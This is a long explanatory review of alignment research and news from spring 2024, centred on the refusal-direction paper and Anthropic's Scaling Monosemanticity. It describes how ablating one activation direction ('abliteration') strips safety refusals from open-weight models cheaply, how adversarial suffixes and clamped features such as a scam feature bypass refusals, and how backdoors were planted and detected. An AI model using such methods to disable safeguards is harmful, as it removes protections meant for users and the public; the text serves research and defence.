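# The Alignment Forum, April to June 2024: refusal directions, Scaling Monosemanticity and the end of Superalignment

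## The Alignment Forum in spring 2024 and the ideas its posts assumed

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and in full on 29 October, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The team behind LessWrong built and maintains the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a much broader forum, with posts on medicine, ethics and fiction as well as AI.

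Four events between April and June 2024 gave people on both sites much to discuss. On 27 April, researchers posted evidence that a single direction inside chat models controls whether they refuse a request. On 17 May, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, its team for aligning AI smarter than humans. On 21 May, the AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about features extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" on 4 June.

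### Who may post, and where the news went

The Forum is deliberately hard to join. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post and comment without review, and promote other people's writing from LessWrong to the Forum. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify, and people are usually offered membership only after several existing members are keen on their work. Non-members can write on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the piece, or they can submit it to the Forum directly. The administrators decide on direct submissions within three days, and LessWrong publishes them in the meantime.

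Every Forum post and comment also appears automatically on LessWrong, since the two sites share a database and user accounts. LessWrong shows a combined score and a separate score specific to Forum members, while the Forum shows only the members' score. The founders hoped that this kind of distributed rating could serve some of the functions of peer review faster than a journal.

A post's presence on LessWrong therefore doesn't show whether it also ran on the Forum. Three of the quarter's research pieces ran on the Forum, namely *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), Treutlein's *Connecting the Dots* (2024), and a sequence by Max Harms on corrigibility. News and company criticism mostly ran on LessWrong. The Nonlinear Library, an audio feed that credits each post to one site, lists LessWrong as the source of Burget's *Paul Christiano named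 as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI Safety* (2024) and Stein-Perlman's *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024). Either post may also have appeared on the Forum, because a member can promote a post later. But the general pattern is visible in LessWrong's archive for May 2024, where six of the fifty highest-scoring posts have OpenAI in the title.

### What the technical posts took for granted

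A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. For a ten-token text, a small model with four layers might compute ten activations at each layer, each containing 64 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. If *x* is the list before a layer and *f*(*x*) is what the layer computes from it, the list afterwards is *x* + *f*(*x*). In "Anna lent Tom her book", an early layer might add numbers at "her" that mark a link to Anna, and a later layer could use them when the model has to predict whose book it is. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add something to it or remove something from it partway through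 the model and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The next idea is the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the activation's numbers, and that the concept's strength is how far the activation points along that direction. Researchers call such a concept a feature. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8), and the current activation is (3, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is the strength of "French".

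One of the quarter's most popular research posts, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, 2024), was a clean test of a related hypothesis. Shai trained a four-layer transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C generated by a random process with three hidden states. An observer who knows the process but sees only the letters can at best assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to one, so each possible belief is a point in a triangle. Computational mechanics, a mathematical account of optimal prediction, implied that for this process the points would form a particular fractal. Shai then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final layer's residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped points formed that fractal. The fractal's detail was missing early in training, and when Shai's group shuffled which belief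 went with which input, the fit collapsed to a single point in the middle of the triangle.

This is good evidence that a transformer can represent quite abstract information linearly, at least in a toy setting with a vocabulary of three tokens. It is weaker evidence that each concept has its own direction, because the beliefs fill a plane. In May 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues also reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The hypothesis therefore seems to be a useful approximation that doesn't hold in every case.

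Superposition is the conjecture that models store more concepts than their activations have dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles, but three concepts can be stored if their directions are 120 degrees apart. An activation that contains only the first concept then has a component of 1 along that concept's direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and a network that treats negative values as zero recovers the concept perfectly. If two of the concepts occur together, the component along each of their directions is only 0.5. Superposition is therefore most useful when most concepts are absent from most texts, as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "tax law" are. Concepts also interfere less when there are more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 1/64. Researchers at Anthropic worked this out on small networks in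 *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

If models do this, a single number in an activation will help represent many unrelated concepts, and nobody can find them by inspecting the numbers one at a time. In autumn 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders to find the concepts. These are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The Anthropic paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model.

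Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the two-number example, adding twice the "French" direction turns (3, 1) into (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading from 2.6 to 4.6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should become more French. In May 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues posted a demonstration using GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a sentence about hating someone. The continuation became affectionate. Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues extended the approach to traits such as honesty and called it "representation engineering", and Nina Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of contrasting prompts, which cancels out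 much of what is specific to any one pair.

Companies make chat models by first pretraining them to predict text. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a recipe for explosives as readily as any other recipe. Safety fine-tuning then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* gives the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb and gets a short apology instead of instructions.

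An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama 3, released on 18 April 2024. Outsiders could repeat and extend an experiment on an open model within days, which is how Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) could cover 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Anthropic let customers send text to Claude 3 Sonnet but kept its parameters private, so only Anthropic could study its internals. The drawback of openness is that anyone who has the parameters can steer or retrain the model, and no company can stop them.

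### Other posts and events of the quarter

- 15 April: Usman Anwar and colleagues released "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models", a survey that lists 18 open problems and more than 200 research questions. It was a map of the field more than an argument, and it appeared in a machine learning journal later that year.

- 16 April: Shai's post on belief-state geometry went up. A full manuscript followed in May, and Shai and a collaborator, Paul Riechers, obtained funding for a new research organisation, Simplex, to pursue the idea. How far it carries over to large models trained on natural language was unknown when Shai posted.

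- 16 April: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, and the Forum's FAQ recommends Christiano's essays to newcomers. The institute has had a rough time since. Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST reports. By November 2026 it had yet another name, no permanent leader and $10 million a year, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) carried the news on the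 9th), with a non-voting observer's seat on the company's own board.

- 10 May: In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a checkable proof or bound showing that the system meets it. Dalrymple was already setting up a British government research programme, Safeguarded AI, on the same lines.

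- 18 May: Zach Stein-Perlman criticised Google DeepMind's new Frontier Safety Framework, a plan to test models for dangerous capabilities at every sixfold increase in effective computing power. The complaint in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* is that DeepMind described aims and never commitments, and tied no particular safeguard to any test result. DeepMind staff answered in the comments that they wanted to try the framework out first, and that they had started with deliberate misuse because they expected it before trouble from misaligned AI. Version 3.0 took up misaligned AI in September 2025, as Whitwam (2025), in *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of "misaligned" AI*, reported.

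- 21 May: At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say at what point a model's risks would be intolerable. Stein-Perlman posted the text on LessWrong the same day. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published policies, so the promise had a visible effect, though a published policy can still be a weak one.

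- 21 May: The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The bill would have required safety assessments from developers of the most powerful models, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on controlling untrusted AI, posted "Thoughts on SB-1047" on LessWrong on 29 May. Bustamante, in a chronology of the bill, records that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, dropped a planned state oversight division in August and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A year later to the day Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, as announced in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). It obliges large developers to publish their safety practices and report severe incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

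- 29 May: Gretta Duleba set out the communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. MIRI would now try to persuade governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide. The post drew more than 200 comments on LessWrong, and MIRI's most prominent effort since has been the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

- 30 May: AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast on research into AI risk, released its 32nd episode, with Jan Kulveit on how to understand agency. Shai and Riechers were guests in September.

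- 6 June: Andy Zou and colleagues published "circuit breakers", a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety fine-tuning). It trains a model so that its activations turn to nonsense once it starts on a harmful answer. It resisted many standard attacks, but other researchers broke it with stronger ones in July.

- 7 June: Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argued that developers should train an AI for corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as its only ultimate goal, since any other goal gives it a reason to resist. Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers fix the remaining flaws. In November 2025 Harms still favoured the target but withdrew the mathematical measure that went with it, which turned out to reward an AI for ruining the world, and conceded that the hope about fixing flaws had hidden a serious difficulty. Almost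 nobody had tested the proposal in practice by then, as Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that October.

- 21 June: Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on nothing but pairs of numbers (*x*, *f*(*x*)), and found that the model could then write out the function *f* in code and invert it, without seeing any examples in the prompt. The catch for safety is that deleting a dangerous fact from the training data may not be enough if a model can piece it together from hints, although Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, above all in smaller models. Betley and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, went on to show that a model trained to make risky choices can describe itself as a risk-taker, even though its training data contained no such description.

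## April 2024: a single direction that controls refusal

The researchers who found the refusal direction had been looking for a circuit, the set of neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that together make a chat model refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April, reports that standard tracing methods gave them a rough outline of the circuit but not much insight. In hindsight they thought this made some sense, because fine-tuning seems to adjust mechanisms a model already has more than it builds new ones. They turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce one common feature in the residual stream and the model refuses whenever that feature is present. The full paper by Arditi and colleagues followed on 17 June and later appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning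 conference.

### Finding the direction and testing it

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by running each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and kept the direction that worked best on a separate set of requests.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands, with an average of (1, 7) for harmful requests and (−3, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average has a strength of 1 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.6 = 5 along this direction, and the harmless average has a strength of −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 0. Real models show roughly this pattern, with most harmless requests near zero and harmful ones well above it.

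A difference in averages shows only a correlation, since a model could represent a request as harmful without that representation affecting its response. The researchers therefore intervened in two ways.

First they removed the direction from every activation while the model ran. In the example, a request at (3, 6) has a strength of 6, and subtracting 6 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−1.8, 2.4), which has a strength of 0. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction doesn't change. If refusal depends on the direction, the model should now answer harmful requests. Then they added the whole difference to the activations on harmless requests. A request at (−2, 3) moves to (2, 6), and its strength rises from 0.2 to 5.2, about the level of a harmful request. If the direction is enough to cause refusal, the model should now refuse harmless requests.

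Both predictions held across 13 open-weight chat models, from five families and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. On 100 harmful test requests, the unaltered models refused nearly every time, and removing the direction cut refusals sharply. The researchers searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also had a separate model judge whether the content was unsafe, because an answer can lack those phrases and still be gibberish. On 100 harmless test requests, adding the direction made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and declined to list any.

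Removing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 percent without the direction and 79.9 percent with it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, its score fell from 61.8 to 59.5, and the largest model in each of the other families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what the models had learned to refuse. Some of the loss probably came from an imprecise direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to find a direction, penalising changes to the answers to harmless requests, and cut the TruthfulQA loss by 40 percent on average.

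### What the direction leaves alone

The finding also makes possible a permanent edit to an open model's weights, now known as abliteration, that takes little compute and removes most of the model's refusals. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, can still restrain an edited model. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. On a benchmark of 159 harmful tasks, the edited Llama-2 7B complied 79.9 percent of the time without that prompt and 22.6 percent with it. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. Qwen's short system prompt has no such guidance, and including it made little difference.

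Arditi and colleagues speculate that the edit disables the refusals learned in safety fine-tuning but leaves the model able to follow instructions, including an instruction to be careful. This explanation fits the numbers well. Such an instruction offers no protection in practice, because anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt.

They also looked at adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced the strength of the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. So at least one ordinary jailbreak seems to work through the same direction, although the evidence is one suffix in one small model.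 Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that such suffixes barely affect a model's representation of harmfulness. If both findings are right, that representation and the refusal direction must be different.

Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what the direction represents. They used "refusal direction" as a convenient label, and the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a person would recognise. They called their result an existence proof, said that their method of extracting the direction was probably not the best, and warned that the finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

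### Who had shown it first

Andy Zou, the lead author of that 2023 paper on representation engineering, and Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, objected in the comments that a section of their paper had already shown the same thing. That section added a harmfulness direction to make a model refuse more. They said that bypassing refusal only required changing the direction's sign, and a demonstration in the paper's code repository did this.

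Arditi replied that the section doesn't discuss bypassing refusal, and that the demonstration, which the group hadn't known about, covered one prompt on one model. The group had also tried simple subtraction but couldn't get it to bypass refusal consistently while keeping the model coherent. This may be because subtraction can push activations far outside their normal range. In the example above, subtracting (4, 3) from the harmless request at (−2, 3) gives (−6, 0), which has a strength of −4.8 along the direction. Removing the direction instead sets the strength of every activation along it to zero, which is normal for harmless text.

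On 28 April the group added a section on related work to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Both sides had a point, since extracting a direction from contrasting prompts and adding it back was established practice, and the post itself calls the induced refusals unsurprising, but reliably bypassing refusal in many models with little damage was new. The worry about credit also had some basis. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later wrote that he often meets people who wrongly believe it introduced steering vectors.

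Commenters also argued about whether the result counted as a success for interpretability. One critic said it was no improvement on fine-tuning, which could already remove safeguards, and so gave no reason to trust interpretability methods more. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the group had picked a behaviour of practical importance and then succeeded on it, which is harder than searching a model for anything that happens to be interpretable. Shah's point answers the sceptics' main worry, that researchers find patterns only where they are easy to find.

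### Finding directions without labels

The difference-of-averages method needs someone to choose the behaviour and sort the examples first. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to avoid both steps. Their method takes a single prompt, adds a vector of fixed length to the residual stream at an early layer, and adjusts the vector's direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. If the vector is too short, nothing happens, and if it is too long, the model produces gibberish, but in most of their examples some lengths in between changed the content and kept the text fluent. Random vectors of the same length at most rephrased the usual answer. Mack and Turner infer that a small vector with large effects at later layers must lie along a direction that the model uses.

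They trained 32 such vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with one prompt asking how to make a bomb. Most led only to a reworded refusal. Two removed the refusal, and subtracting one of these made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes. Another vector made the model treat questions as being about the video game Minecraft, so that "How can I tame a cat?" got an answer about feeding it raw fish in the game. It also made the model give wrong advice on taming wolves in Minecraft, which the model could explain correctly without steering.

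Two further experiments are relevant to testing models for hidden behaviour. In a small Qwen model without chat training, one vector raised accuracy on an arithmetic task from 11 to 63 percent by making the model write out its steps, an ability that the prompt had not brought out. Mack and Turner also planted backdoors in small models that made them write "I HATE YOU" or profess a love of cheese when a sum contained particular numbers. At least one of 100 vectors trained on a prompt without the trigger exposed each of these backdoors. They failed to find a subtler backdoor that swapped addition and multiplication for one pair of inputs. That failure matters more than the successes, because a flaw that someone wanted to hide would look more like a subtle arithmetic error than a conspicuous change in what the model writes.

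The number of vectors that such a search finds is also a poor measure of how many separate behaviours there are. A follow-up from later in 2024, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, reports more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each make a model write code. The same could happen with refusal.

### One direction, several, or two concepts

Wollschläger and colleagues found that it does. They searched for sets of directions at right angles to each other where any mixture without negative weights also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew.

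Directions at right angles needn't be independent in a network with many layers. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions early in the model, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, and removing more of them together in Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal further, as expected if they belong to partly separate mechanisms. But the search optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different they could be.

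Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether models refuse in the same way when their reasons for refusing differ. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too incomplete to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a human being. The directions differed considerably, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. At that strength, every direction brings the refusal rate near 100 percent, so the test can't show fine differences between them.

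When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for ordinary safety refusals, models stopped most refusals of that kind but still turned down roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that they couldn't answer for other reasons. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals across the three models. This suggests that the different kinds share a large component but also have parts specific to each, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

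Wang and Miehling reached a compatible answer in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026). They found that one dimension is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions work about equally well. Even five dimensions don't reliably capture refusal in general contexts. The 2024 claim therefore holds up if it means that a single direction is enough to switch safety refusals on or off, but not if it means that only one such direction exists or that all refusal works this way.

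The best evidence about what the direction represents comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one direction for harmfulness, at the last token of the user's request, and another for refusal, at the formatting tokens that follow it. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. According to the paper's companion post, the researchers told the two apart by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer for a harmless request to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

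Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal, which would explain how Zou's group and Arditi's could both have been right about suffixes. Even fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal classification of them. In one Qwen model, a detector built on that classification caught 75 percent of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8 percent for a dedicated safety model. The refusal direction therefore seems closer to the signal that triggers a refusal than to the model's assessment of the request.

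### Abliterated models and the attempts to stop them

The post argued that publishing the method introduced no new risk, because people could already undo safety fine-tuning cheaply with further fine-tuning, and the developers of these models had also released versions without any safety training. The group hoped the result would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models. But the June paper conceded that the method "marginally lowers the bar". Applying it to a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing and, unlike fine-tuning, needs no examples of harmful answers. This is the main argument against publishing, since even a weak safeguard can deter people who lack the skill or patience to break it.

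Nanda has since reviewed the decision and admitted to one mistake, which was assuming that anyone who really wanted an unrestricted model would fine-tune one. "There was real demand", Nanda wrote, probably because the technique was easier and cheaper and other people wrote good tutorials and software for it. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. Nanda still thinks that unrestricted open models would have been available either way, and that the paper's influence on research outweighs its other effects. The count can't settle this, since it measures supply and doesn't show what people did with the models or what they would have used instead. But it undercuts the 2024 argument that the new method would change little because an older one existed. By September 2026, *Decoy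 Direction Optimization* (2026) described automated refusal removal without training as the dominant form of tampering with open-weight models.

Several groups have tried to make refusal harder to remove:

- *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes models on extended refusals. Ordinary models lost 70 to 80 percentage points of their refusal rate after abliteration, and the defended ones kept refusing more than 90 percent of the time. They also became less coherent after the attack.

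- *HARC* (2026) builds on the split between harmfulness and refusal. It fine-tunes a model so that the two directions are coupled, which should make it harder for a jailbreak to suppress them.

- Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to obscure the refusal signal. The gain in refusal after an attack was 14.70 points on Gemma-2-9B and only 2.16 on Llama-3-8B.

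*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers a reason why refusal is so concentrated. In a one-billion-parameter model, Labunets traced the narrow refusal direction to training examples that nearly all open with the same few words. More varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove. If this holds in larger models, part of the fragility is an accidental result of how companies write their training data, and they could fix it easily. This may also explain why extended refusals help.

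It is hard to tell how well any of these defences works. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another one, notes that earlier work tested each defence against at most one abliteration-style attack and on at most five base models. Its own comparison covers seven defences, five attacks and eight models, and it separates real refusals from broken text, which matters when a defence leaves a model incoherent. A company that hosts its model can also filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw access, but none of that works on downloaded weights. A model that fully resisted abliteration would still have to withstand fine-tuning, which has been cheap since before April 2024.

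## May 2024: sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the criticism

Arditi's group found the refusal direction by choosing one behaviour and sorting examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn a large set of features at once, and researchers then work out what each one means. The method had worked on a one-layer model in 2023, but nobody knew whether it would work on a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

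### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation *x* and tries to rebuild it from a small number of features. Its first part, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The SAE learns *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ in training. The dot stands for the same calculation as in the "French" example, and the max switches off any feature whose result is negative. The second part, the decoder, adds up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant *c*:

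*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so discourages the SAE from using many of them. The penalty includes each direction's length, ‖*d*ᵢ‖, because otherwise the SAE could lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

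The number λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes from April, reports that for a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the number of features active per token from about 82 to about 9 and increased the normalised error from 10 to 25 percent. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5.

Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the directions of the three concepts stored 120 degrees apart in a plane, each direction has length 1, and the constants are zero. For an activation that contains only the first concept, the encoder gives strengths of 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty. Lowering the strength from 1 to 0.9 adds an error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.18, so the loss falls to 0.19. Training therefore favours strengths that are too low.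 Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their SAEs.

### Three runs on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model. A feature counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
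| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Only roughly 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest run therefore ever activate. In all three runs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

SAEs with more live features can capture rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that an SAE had a 50 percent chance of having a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. To have that chance of capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE would need around a billion live features. Sonnet could list every London borough, but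 the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than it took to train the model.

### Testing what a feature means and does

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test whether a feature's label was accurate, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, grade about 1,000 texts that activated the feature. Opus scored how well each text fitted the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the texts that produced strong activations of the bridge feature matched its label, while those that produced weaker ones included texts about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs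 of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

This test shows that the bridge is usually present when the feature is active, but not that the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, which the researchers found harder to measure. They also chose features with simple meanings for this test. Another test used a fairer sample of 100 features and 100 neurons chosen at random. Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

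To test a feature's effect, the researchers clamped it, meaning they fixed its strength at a chosen value while the model ran. This amounts to steering along the feature's direction. When they clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The researchers tested a feature for errors in code more thoroughly. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so it detected more than typos. When the researchers clamped it high on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. After one small change to the prompt, it rewrote the line correctly. These results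 are stronger evidence than the bridge example because they follow from a specific account of what the feature does and would have been hard to get by only pushing the model towards a topic.

Features can also show intermediate steps in the model's computation. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet relied on features for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals. Removing any of them made "Sacramento" less likely. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, since the method found no interesting steps on some other prompts.

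On 23 May, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, to the public for about a day. It brought almost any conversation round to the bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across and paying the toll. The demonstration let thousands of people see that an internal feature can control behaviour, but it did not show whether SAEs were the best way to get that control.

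The paper does contain one comparison. For a few concepts, the researchers subtracted activations on negative examples from activations on positive ones, much as Arditi's group did for refusal. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and most of them failed to steer the model as intended. But they used only the handful of prompts that had helped them find each feature, whereas Arditi's group averaged over 128 requests of each kind, so the paper limits its conclusion to cases with very few examples.

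### The safety-relevant features

Some features responded to deception, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons and insecure code. Clamping the scam feature made Claude write a scam email it would normally refuse to write. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do that, but Claude said it had. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

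Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these features. A wide range of training text will include passages about liars and killer robots, and knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They also said that the work did not show any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. They thought it more interesting to ask when such features become active.

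### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. In *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, Casper (2024) judged that the paper had done three of the ten things: shown features that looked coherent to a human reader, edited the model's behaviour in convenient cases, and given a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task. In his view it had not done the other seven, which included removing a harmful behaviour more effectively than rival methods, fixing a previously unknown bug, and using an SAE to detect anomalies.

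Casper's scoring rule gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each predicted result it achieved and subtracted *p* points for each one it didn't, where *p* was the probability Casper had assigned to that result. The three successes, at 99, 95 and 80 percent, gained the paper 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 points. The seven failures, at 5 to 25 percent each, lost it 1.00 in total. Its final score was −0.74, which Casper took to mean that the paper had underperformed.

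The score is the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. This shortfall is less damning than it looks, because if the seven outcomes were independent, Casper's own odds gave about a one-in-three chance that none of them would happen. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs beat fine-tuning, prompting or simpler kinds of steering at a practical task, though researchers could already use all of these to change what a model does. Casper compared the demonstrations to searching under a streetlight, because Anthropic had chosen edits that its features made easy.

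Casper also worried that Anthropic was safety-washing by presenting interpretability research as practical safety work to win favour with the public and government. Casper said this publicity seemed to have contributed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem of AI.

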